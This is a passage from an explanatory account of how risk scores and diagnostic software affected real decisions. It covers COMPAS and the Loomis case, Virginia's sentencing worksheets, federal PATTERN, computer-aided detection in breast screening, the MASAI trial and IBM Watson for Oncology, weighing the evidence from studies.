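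Loomis also argued that COMPAS describes groups, while a court owes each defendant an individual sentence. The state's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even without a violent offence on record. The justices agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But they held that the score gives a judge useful extra information when other factors also support the sentence.

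His remaining argument was about COMPAS's use of sex. Loomis contended that the software treats sex as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compares men with men and women with women. The justices held that taking sex into account makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on sex in sentencing him. They did not rule on whether COMPAS's use of sex violates the separate right to equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

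In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence without a dissent. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

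- Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant checking as populations change.
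- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply when a defendant is on the borderline between prison and probation. A judge may use a low score to spare the defendant prison but may not use a score to decide whether the defendant goes to prison, even though these are the same decision.

In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. In another, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the lawyers on both sides had few answers when the justices asked how COMPAS works. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe.

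The score probably did not lengthen Loomis's own sentence. Horne said afterwards that he would have imposed the same one without it. Loomis's lawyer points out in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) that the court of appeals thought Horne had relied on the score. Horne and Babler were both explaining their own decisions after a challenge, so neither account is strong evidence. A better answer needs many cases and some way to estimate what the judges would have done without a score.

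### Virginia's checklist

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and, according to *Assessing Risk*, adopted risk assessment to keep nonviolent offenders out of prison and so offset the cost of longer stays for violent ones. The state aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or another lighter punishment. Defenders of such schemes usually rely on the criminologist Norval Morris, who argued that a punishment should not exceed what the offender deserves, but that a judge may consider risk within that limit.

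The Virginia score is a points total that a probation officer or prosecutor adds up on a worksheet, with no machine learning or trade secrets involved. Being under 30 adds 13 points, for instance, and five or more earlier incarcerations add 9. If the total is below a cut-off, the officer ticks a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

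*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose risk scores were just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were alike in almost everything except the recommendation, so any difference in their sentences probably came from it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one.

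To estimate the overall effect, the two economists compared offenders eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the score came into use statewide in July 2002. This method cancels out any trend that affected both groups equally. The score barely changed the average sentence for nonviolent offenders. Judges had reacted both when the box was ticked and when it was left empty. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest estimated scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

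Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that this reshuffling reduced crime, as it should have if judges had learned something new about risk from the scores. Their main estimate is a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders had the opposite of its intended effect. A high score could only raise the top of the recommended range, by 50%, 100% or 300%, yet the average sentence for rape fell by about 24% after the state introduced the score. Several judges suggested to the researchers that sentences fell because a low score protects a judge from public anger if the offender commits another crime.

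### Leniency towards the young

Judges' attitudes to age help explain why the nonviolent score did not reduce crime. Young people are the most likely to reoffend, so the score counts youth heavily against them, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Among offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. The score still raised this group's chance of incarceration by about 4 points relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges always followed the score, the rise was 15 points.

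The judges were making a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, because they were sparing the wrong people. But they had a good reason to overrule the score if a sentence should also reflect blame. In the journal version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the scores, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants.

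### Race in Virginia

Black defendants had higher scores than white defendants, yet Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the statewide racial gap in sentences changed. Their estimates were too imprecise to exclude a rise of up to 12% in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the judges who responded most to the score, black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

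Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia by Yi-Jen Ho, a management researcher there. Recommending an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. These results are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of almost no average effect, because Ho's figures are for people who got the recommendation and leave out those who were sentenced more harshly because they didn't get one.

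Ho also concludes that following the score reduces reoffending. When judges accepted a recommendation against incarceration, about 14% of offenders reoffended, compared with 25.71% when judges incarcerated the person anyway. As Tulane University presents it, this comparison is weak evidence, because judges may have incarcerated people who seemed more dangerous for reasons the worksheet does not cover. Those people might have reoffended more often whatever their sentence.

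Ho found that judges rejected the recommendation more often when the low-risk offender was black. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get an alternative punishment than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac found a significant racial difference among offenders with high scores, but not among low-risk offenders. Both studies suggest that judges' discretion added to the disparity, but their findings differ on which defendants it affected.

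### Broward's sentences

Bahl, Topaz and colleagues found in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* that sentences in Broward County, Florida, changed in line with COMPAS risk scores after the county adopted the tool. They collected more than 10,000 court records from before and after the adoption, and modelled how judges decide on confinement, using a diagram of which factors influence which. People with low scores were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before COMPAS, and people with high scores were much more likely to be. Confinement fell for both black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. The findings seem to contradict David Scharf, an official at the Broward sheriff's office, who told ProPublica that the county, which uses COMPAS at bail hearings, did not use it in sentencing because the risk factors had no bearing on a sentence.

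Both accounts could be true. A defendant kept in jail before trial because of a high score may plead guilty to get out sooner, or receive a sentence equal to the time already served. The score would then affect the sentence even if the sentencing judge never saw it. But there is little evidence of this effect. Judge John Hurley, who ran most of Broward's bail hearings, said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years, and ProPublica found only a slight correlation between scores and time in jail before trial.

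Something other than COMPAS may also have caused the change. Broward adopted the scores in 2008 because its jails were crowded, and crowding alone could have led judges to confine fewer low-risk people. Bahl and colleagues cautiously describe their aim as finding "potential associations".

A risk score can reduce confinement for both black and white defendants and still widen the gap between them. In an invented example, judges used to confine 45 of 100 black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants. They then start using a score that rates 50 of the black defendants and 75 of the white defendants as low risk. If they confine 20% of the low-risk defendants and 60% of the others, whatever their race, they confine 40 black defendants and 30 white defendants, and the gap grows from 5 to 10.

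| | Before the score | With the score | With the score and leniency for the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants confined | 45 | 40 | 32 |
| White defendants confined | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| Gap | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Both groups benefit from the score, but white defendants benefit more because more of them have low scores. The last column shows what happens if 20 black and 5 white defendants with higher scores are under 23 and judges treat them as if their scores were low. The gap then shrinks, because most of these young defendants are black. If judges were more lenient towards young white defendants than young black ones, the gap could widen again.

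### Rich and poor defendants

Experiments can avoid the uncertainties of court records. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested 340 judges with experience of criminal sentencing. They varied whether the judges saw risk assessment information and whether the defendant was relatively affluent or poor. The same information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction did not explain the result.

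This experiment is good evidence that a score can change how judges see poverty, but the judges were not sentencing a real person. In real Virginia cases, judges were more likely to divert unemployed defendants than employed ones with the same score. That comparison does not show how judges treated unemployed people before the score existed, so it does not measure the same thing as the experiment. Still, it is a reason not to assume the experimental effect occurs in every court.

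### The choice of cut-off

A score can also mislead a judge who takes its labels too literally. In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025) used a test sample of 1,440 Broward defendants to calculate what would happen if a judge jailed everyone at or above a given COMPAS score. With a cut-off of 4, the judge would jail 577 people who did not go on to reoffend and release 73 who did. With a cut-off of 7, the numbers would be 239 and 275. A cut-off of 9 would produce the fewest mistakes overall.

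Engel and colleagues call this an "anti-defendant bias", and object that neither legislators nor the public chose how to balance the two kinds of mistake. Northpointe's manual leaves the cut-off to the user, but the researchers reply that nobody tells judges how heavily a low cut-off counts against defendants. Their figures show what could happen if a court followed the score mechanically, but not what judges in Broward did.

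### Modest effects on average

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research on bail and sentencing as a whole that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on judges' decisions. One analysis they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool and the odds of reoffending 15% lower, but it rated more than half of the studies as being at serious risk of bias. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools had changed racial disparities, and it also reported a shortage of good studies.

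The one randomized field trial, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases, found no significant effect on how often judges wrongly released or wrongly restricted a defendant. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. The trial is the strongest evidence in the review, but it covered bail decisions, so it cannot show how scores affect prison terms.

Simulations had predicted much larger benefits. In one study of bail decisions, a machine-learning model could in theory have reduced either pretrial misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges had released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Stevenson and Doleac think such studies overestimate judges' mistakes, because a judge who releases a high-risk teenager may be deliberately showing mercy.

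The effects were also modest because many judges pay little attention to the scores. Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool, mostly for organizational reasons rather than distrust of technology. In a survey of Virginia judges, 38% said they relied primarily on their own experience. One judge there said, "I also don't go to psychics". The score's influence in Virginia also appeared to decline over the years, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it. Laboratory studies have found that bias in other settings, however.

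People can be harmed even when the average effect is small. Virginia's average was close to zero because longer sentences for some people cancelled out shorter ones for others, and a case like Zilly's would barely move a statewide figure.

### PATTERN and early release

A risk score can also affect how much of a sentence a prisoner serves. The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk assessment for federal prisoners, and the Department of Justice built one called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). Prisoners can earn credits by taking part in programmes, but generally only those with a minimum or low risk rating can use the credits to leave prison early. PATTERN may therefore have a more direct effect than a score at a sentencing hearing, where a judge can disregard it.

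A 2021 review by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, found that PATTERN overestimated the general risk of reoffending for black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, and underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some minority groups. The department revised the tool in 2022 and continued to use it.

### The law in 2026

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, leaving the Wisconsin ruling in place, but that ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. Other states set their own rules, and Kentucky already required sentencing judges to consider risk assessments when the Loomis court ruled. By 2019, Stevenson and Doleac had counted 28 states that used risk tools at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) describes judges as cautiously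 engaging with AI in sentencing, and warns that tools built on past arrests and charges tend to reproduce racial and economic disparities.

Virginia now has a law on AI tools in sentencing. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, as it stood in June 2026, defines such a tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, which seems broad enough to include simple statistical scores as well as machine learning. The law requires human involvement in every sentencing decision and lets a defendant challenge a tool's recommendation on any ground existing law allows. Paul Zilly had both protections in Wisconsin in 2013. A human judge sentenced him, and his appeal took six months off his prison term.

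## Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was early diagnostic software that doctors used on a mass scale. Like a risk score in court, it is only advisory. The program marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a radiologist decides whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

The first CAD program approved in the United States was the ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology in California. Announcing the approval in June, the FDA (1998) estimated that radiologists missed 20 of every 100 cancers in routine screening. About half of those had visible signs that the radiologist overlooked, and the other half looked benign. In R2's own studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, the program raised the number of cancers found from about 80 in 100 to almost 88. If these figures were right, CAD would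 find most of the cancers that radiologists overlooked.

### How the programs worked

A typical CAD program of that period processed a mammogram in four steps:

1. A laser scanner turned the X-ray film into a digital image. Digital mammography machines later made this step unnecessary.
2. The program searched the image for clusters of tiny bright specks, which are calcium deposits, and for dense patches that might be tumours.
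3. It measured features of each candidate spot that engineers had chosen in advance, such as size, shape, brightness and how ragged the edge was.
4. A formula fitted to earlier images combined these measurements into a score. If the score passed a cut-off, the program put a mark on the spot.

The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram unaided, then turn on the device's marks and look again at those places. Under the FDA's rule for devices of this type, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces, they are not intended to replace a radiologist's review, sort patients by urgency or recommend a diagnosis.

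Nearly all the marks were false alarms. A program meant to catch overlooked cancers needs a low cut-off, which lets through many harmless spots. Cancer is also rare among women screened. About five in every 1,000 have it, and radiologists find about four of the five without help. The radiologist Constance Lehman and her colleagues later calculated that, even on the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

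### Payment came before large studies

Few clinics bought CAD at first. In 2000 Congress ordered Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, to pay an extra $15 when a clinic used CAD on a film mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. Clinics earned the fee each time they ran the program, whether or not its marks helped anyone. Diagnostic Imaging's *More CAD firms reach market as prospects for adoption grow* puts the fee at $17.74 from January 2002, and AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) reports a rise to $19.13 in March 2003.

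*CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) describes research that linked Medicare's payments to the rise in CAD use. Clinics used CAD on about 5% of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2001 and about 27% in 2003. Those were film mammograms, so the switch to digital machines, which made CAD easier to run, cannot explain the increase. By 2008 the share was 74%.

Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, who led that research, said that use "skyrocketed" after Congress acted, despite uncertainty about whether CAD was safe and effective in practice, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. Three years earlier, he had noted in Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* that 10% of American mammography clinics had adopted CAD within three years of its approval, without any large review of how it performed in ordinary clinics. Clinics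 overreached in an unusual way, by using CAD on the women it was built for before anyone had adequately tested it on them under everyday conditions.

### Fenton's study of ordinary clinics

Fenton and his colleagues published such a review in 2007, nine years after the approval. They collected 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State, and used cancer registries to find out who received a cancer diagnosis within a year. Seven of the clinics began using the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Their results before and after were:

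| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| PPV of a recall | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The rise in sensitivity may well have been due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. The drop in specificity and the 20% rise in biopsies were too large to be explained by chance. Across all 43 clinics, the AUROC of the radiologists' readings was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Fenton's team calculated that CAD would lead to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each extra cancer found, assuming that the gain in sensitivity was real.

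The share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) also rose, from 28% to 37%, possibly because CAD programs tend to mark calcium specks, a common sign of DCIS. DCIS consists of abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous. Finding it early may prevent an invasive cancer or lead to treatment that the woman never needed.

Some of the increase in recalls may have been a drift back to the average, because the seven clinics had recalled slightly fewer women than the others before they bought CAD. But their recall rate rose well above the 112 per 1,000 at clinics that never used CAD. MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* reported that Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the results "a substantial hit to this technology".

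### Why the early tests looked better

Many early studies measured whether a program could mark known cancers on selected mammograms. That is easier than helping a radiologist who doesn't know which woman has cancer, and the results depend heavily on which mammograms are selected. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports one such test. The program marked 10 of 11 cancers that reviewers judged had been missed earlier, but only 5 of 20 that had shown minimal signs. It also marked 82% of the cases without cancer.

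Nineteen radiologists read the same 120 cases with and without CAD. With it, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings of women who had it, up from 32%, and wrongly recalled the woman in 24% of readings of healthy women, up from 17%. They made 58 more correct calls and 118 more false alarms, and many patients would accept about two more false alarms for each extra cancer detected.

But 31 of the 120 cases were cancers, about one in four, compared with about 5.5 per 1,000 in Fenton's data. If CAD changed the radiologists' sensitivity and false positive rate by the same amounts in that population, it would find about 0.54 more cancers and cause 69 more false alarms per 1,000 women, or nearly 130 false alarms for each extra cancer found. The lower cancer rate is enough by itself to make an attractive trade-off a poor one. The test cases were also unusually hard, so this calculation illustrates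 the problem but does not predict real recall rates.

### The defence of CAD

CAD's defenders preferred studies in which a radiologist records a verdict without CAD and then immediately records another with CAD's marks visible. Each woman serves as her own comparison, which removes differences between clinics. Partly because of such studies, some defenders estimated that CAD increased sensitivity by 20%. But a radiologist who knows the marks are coming may read less carefully the first time, which would exaggerate the gain.

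The defenders also had a randomized trial. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, researchers in England assigned 31,057 women to have their mammograms read by one radiologist with CAD, by two radiologists without it, or in both ways. The two methods found almost the same share of cancers, with slightly more recalls when one radiologist used CAD. So CAD might replace the second reader in countries that use two. But American clinics mostly used one reader and added CAD, rather than using it to replace a second reader.

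Their other reply was that Fenton had tested old software. All seven clinics used one product, on film, and R2 had updated it since 2002. Fenton's team answered that they knew of no study in ordinary clinics where a newer version had found more cancers. Their results also hadn't improved when they left out each clinic's first three months with CAD. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues expected CAD to become increasingly important to radiologists if designers paid more attention to some neglected problems.

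### Lehman's larger study

In 2015, Lehman and her colleagues tested the defenders' argument on newer data, 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. About four-fifths of the mammograms were read with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. The researchers concluded that insurers were paying more than $400 million a year for CAD with no established benefit to women.

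This study did not confirm that CAD increased recalls. Radiologists recalled 8.7% of women with CAD and 9.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Newer programs may have produced fewer false marks, or radiologists may have learned to ignore them. The evidence that CAD sent healthy women for unnecessary tests is therefore fairly good for the early clinics but weak for later ones. Women sent for these tests faced more imaging, days of worry and sometimes a needle biopsy.

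Missed cancers would be a more serious harm. A radiologist may assume an unmarked area is safe, and in one experiment radiologists were less likely to act on visible tumours that CAD had left unmarked. Among the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, or about six more missed cancers in every 100. But the difference was only just statistically significant, and Lehman's team advised caution because it came from a subgroup. The clinics may also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. Neither of the two large American studies measured deaths.

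### A randomized trial of newer software

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a later generation of software, with much better results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with a program called Transpara.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination with a score up to 9, and two read each examination with a score of 10. About 7% of examinations scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to turn on these marks only at the end of a reading. A radiologist always made the final decision.

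Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening:

| | With Transpara | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the invasive ones were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were confined cancers like DCIS, but the trial found no increase in the low-grade type that is most likely to be harmless.

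Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm, so the trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted 1.55 per 1,000 women with Transpara and 1.76 with standard screening, a ratio of 0.88 with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that requirement.

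Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes having 82 interval cancers instead of 93 as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also treats the reduction as nonsignificant, though the panel still expects AI to have a role in screening.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers: 262 / (262 + 93) and 338 / (338 + 82). Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused illness. Longer follow-up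 would be needed to determine how many women benefited.

### What had changed since CAD

Transpara is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It learns from example images which visual patterns indicate cancer, so engineers no longer have to choose the features it measures. This probably explains part of the better result, but MASAI did not compare Transpara with older CAD, and Swedish radiologists recall far fewer women than American radiologists.

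The way radiologists used the software also mattered. CAD's marks could only add suspicion to an unchanged reading, so they pushed radiologists towards more recalls. A low score from Transpara could reassure them, and Hernström and colleagues say they showed the scores partly to discourage false alarms on low-risk mammograms. The radiologists also used their own judgement when scores were high, recalling only 38.9% of the women whom the program placed in its extra-high-risk group, roughly the top 1%. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, researchers added AI to a single radiologist's reading in different ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers than with two radiologists. Hernström's team suggests that both the software and the way radiologists used it could explain the difference.

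CAD had spread to most American screening before anyone ran a study as large as Lehman's. The Swedish researchers checked safety in the first 80,033 women before they reported on the whole trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the increase in cancers found was not yet statistically significant, and the researchers claimed only that detection had not fallen.

Some screening programmes were already using AI before the interval cancer results came out, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it. MASAI tested one version of one program, on one maker's X-ray machines, and did not record race or ethnicity. As with CAD, it is unclear whether results for one version apply to later ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial's version with a newer one. The newer version gave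 its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the trial's version, but both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

England is testing AI on a larger scale before deciding whether to use it more widely. Its £10 million trial, which began in November 2026, is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

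## IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested treatments for cancer. IBM named it after a computer system that had won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and was selling it to hospitals by the middle of the decade. The medical news site STAT investigated the product in 2017. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of the STAT article, reports that more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the program, and that no clinical trial had tested whether it worked.

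### How it ranked treatments

A doctor or nurse first entered the patient's details, such as age, cancer stage, mutations and earlier treatment. There were 270 possible attributes for breast cancer, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in cases, then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The program sorted the possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (yellow or orange) and "not recommended" (red), and showed journal articles as supporting evidence. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient.

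By the end of 2015 the program had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*. But its treatment rankings came from training cases rather than from those pages, and it searched the literature separately for articles to go with them. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed that the articles did not always match the recommendations. For some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, the program recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug that he normally used only after the cancer had spread there. The study it cited was about patients whose cancer had spread. Kang could not find out why the program had chosen the drug.

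IBM kept the scoring method confidential. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, inferred part of it from the online appendix to a study. The system fed a list of values describing the patient into an unspecified machine-learning engine, which apparently matched them to treatments. Although Watson was described as a machine that read text, Coiera suspected that its core might be an ordinary statistical classifier.

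### Learning one hospital's preferences

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York trained the program. STAT's reporters watched three of them work on bladder cancer with five IBM engineers. They discussed what to recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder then seldom cured anyone, and that there was little evidence for the alternatives. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said it was hard to know whether an option without evidence should be green, the program's color for recommended treatments. The doctors still had to give the program an answer, and they went on to the next scenario.

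Each training case paired a description of a patient with the treatment the MSK specialists would choose. Training adjusted the program's rankings to match those choices and did not take into account whether patients survived.

Suppose the specialists prefer drug A for a certain tumour, but drug B would keep patients alive longer. Every training case for that tumour would list A as the right answer, so the program would learn to put A in green. If it ranked B first, training would correct the error. Adding more cases of the same kind would only strengthen the preference for A. To learn that B is better, the program would need records of many patients who had received each drug, including how long they survived and how ill they were to begin with. The specialists' preference was a proxy for the best treatment, and the program could not learn where that proxy was wrong.

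Many of the training patients were also invented. MSK says that it began with real patients' data, but that IBM later decided "synthetic" cases, made up to represent groups of MSK patients, would work better. Invented patients have no outcomes, so the program could not have learned about survival from these cases.

MSK used synthetic cases because standards of care change quickly and old records can teach outdated treatments. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled that guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference presentation. Andrew Seidman, another trainer, openly defended building MSK's opinions into Watson because he considered the hospital's vast experience the next best thing to randomized trials. He wanted doctors who rarely saw a given cancer to benefit from that experience. A program that imitated good specialists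 could well be useful to such doctors, but IBM was promising more.

### IBM's claims and the internal slides

One IBM sales representative said that the program could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, denied that training at a single hospital caused any bias, saying that "the sheer amount of data" removed it. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general. Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. For example, a senior doctor at Jupiter told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation".

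In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, presented internal slides that collected complaints from customers and the company's own medical specialists. STAT obtained the slides and reported on them in July 2018. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them largely to Watson's training. IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the system on a small number of synthetic cases, and its recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists for each cancer type instead of "guidelines or evidence".

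Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* adds that the number of training cases was set "without statistical input" and some of the program's advice conflicted with national guidelines. According to the slides, IBM had also designed studies to produce favourable results. A doctor at Jupiter complained that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

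Norden was more positive in public. He left IBM in early August 2017. In STAT's first article, published that September, he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product. Nobody had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes, he said, and bringing the best information to a medical decision was "a no-brainer". But a parachute's benefit is obvious because almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without one dies. A cancer patient without Watson still has a doctor, so the benefit of adding Watson could be small or even negative, and it would take a trial to find out.

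IBM called the 2018 report neither accurate nor timely. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes a statement in which the company said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had "supported care" for more than 84,000 patients. IBM also said it had released 11 software updates in the past year, some of which added national treatment guidelines. The slides were a year old by then, so IBM may have fixed some of the faults. But it also continued to claim that it had trained the program on real patients' data, which MSK's account at least partly contradicts.

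### The man with severe bleeding

The best-known example from the slides is a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The program recommended a treatment that could have killed him. It included a drug with a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, against use in patients with serious bleeding.

The patient was probably a test case. MSK said it believed that the unsafe recommendations in the documents came from IBM's testing of the system and had not gone to actual patients. MSK had helped build the program and so was not neutral, but its explanation is plausible because IBM's engineers were already writing invented cases for the training. How the error arose is unclear. Perhaps none of the few training cases combined this cancer with heavy bleeding, so the program never learned the exception.

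The Japan Times (2018) noted that there were no reports of the program harming patients. Morris went further and wrote that "no patients were harmed", but nobody could have known that. No study had compared the outcomes of patients whose doctors used the program with those of patients whose doctors did not. If a bad recommendation had shortened the life of someone with advanced cancer, the death might easily have been attributed to the disease. The evidence shows that the program produced unsafe recommendations, most likely in testing, but there are no known injuries.

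### Studies of agreement with doctors

Most published research on the program measured *concordance*. Researchers entered a hospital's cases and counted how often the program agreed with the treatment its doctors had chosen. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported 93% agreement on 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. Norden and other IBM employees co-wrote the paper.

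Coiera objected to how the 93% agreement rate was calculated. The hospital's panel of specialists had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while the program processed the cases in 2016. To allow for new treatments, the panel reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, but not those where they agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement rate. Before the review, the rate was 73%. Even the 73% included every case where the panel's choice appeared anywhere in the program's "for consideration" group. The panel's choice was among the program's green recommendations in only 46% of cases.

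*Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) found a similar gap between the two ways of counting at a South Korean hospital. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea.

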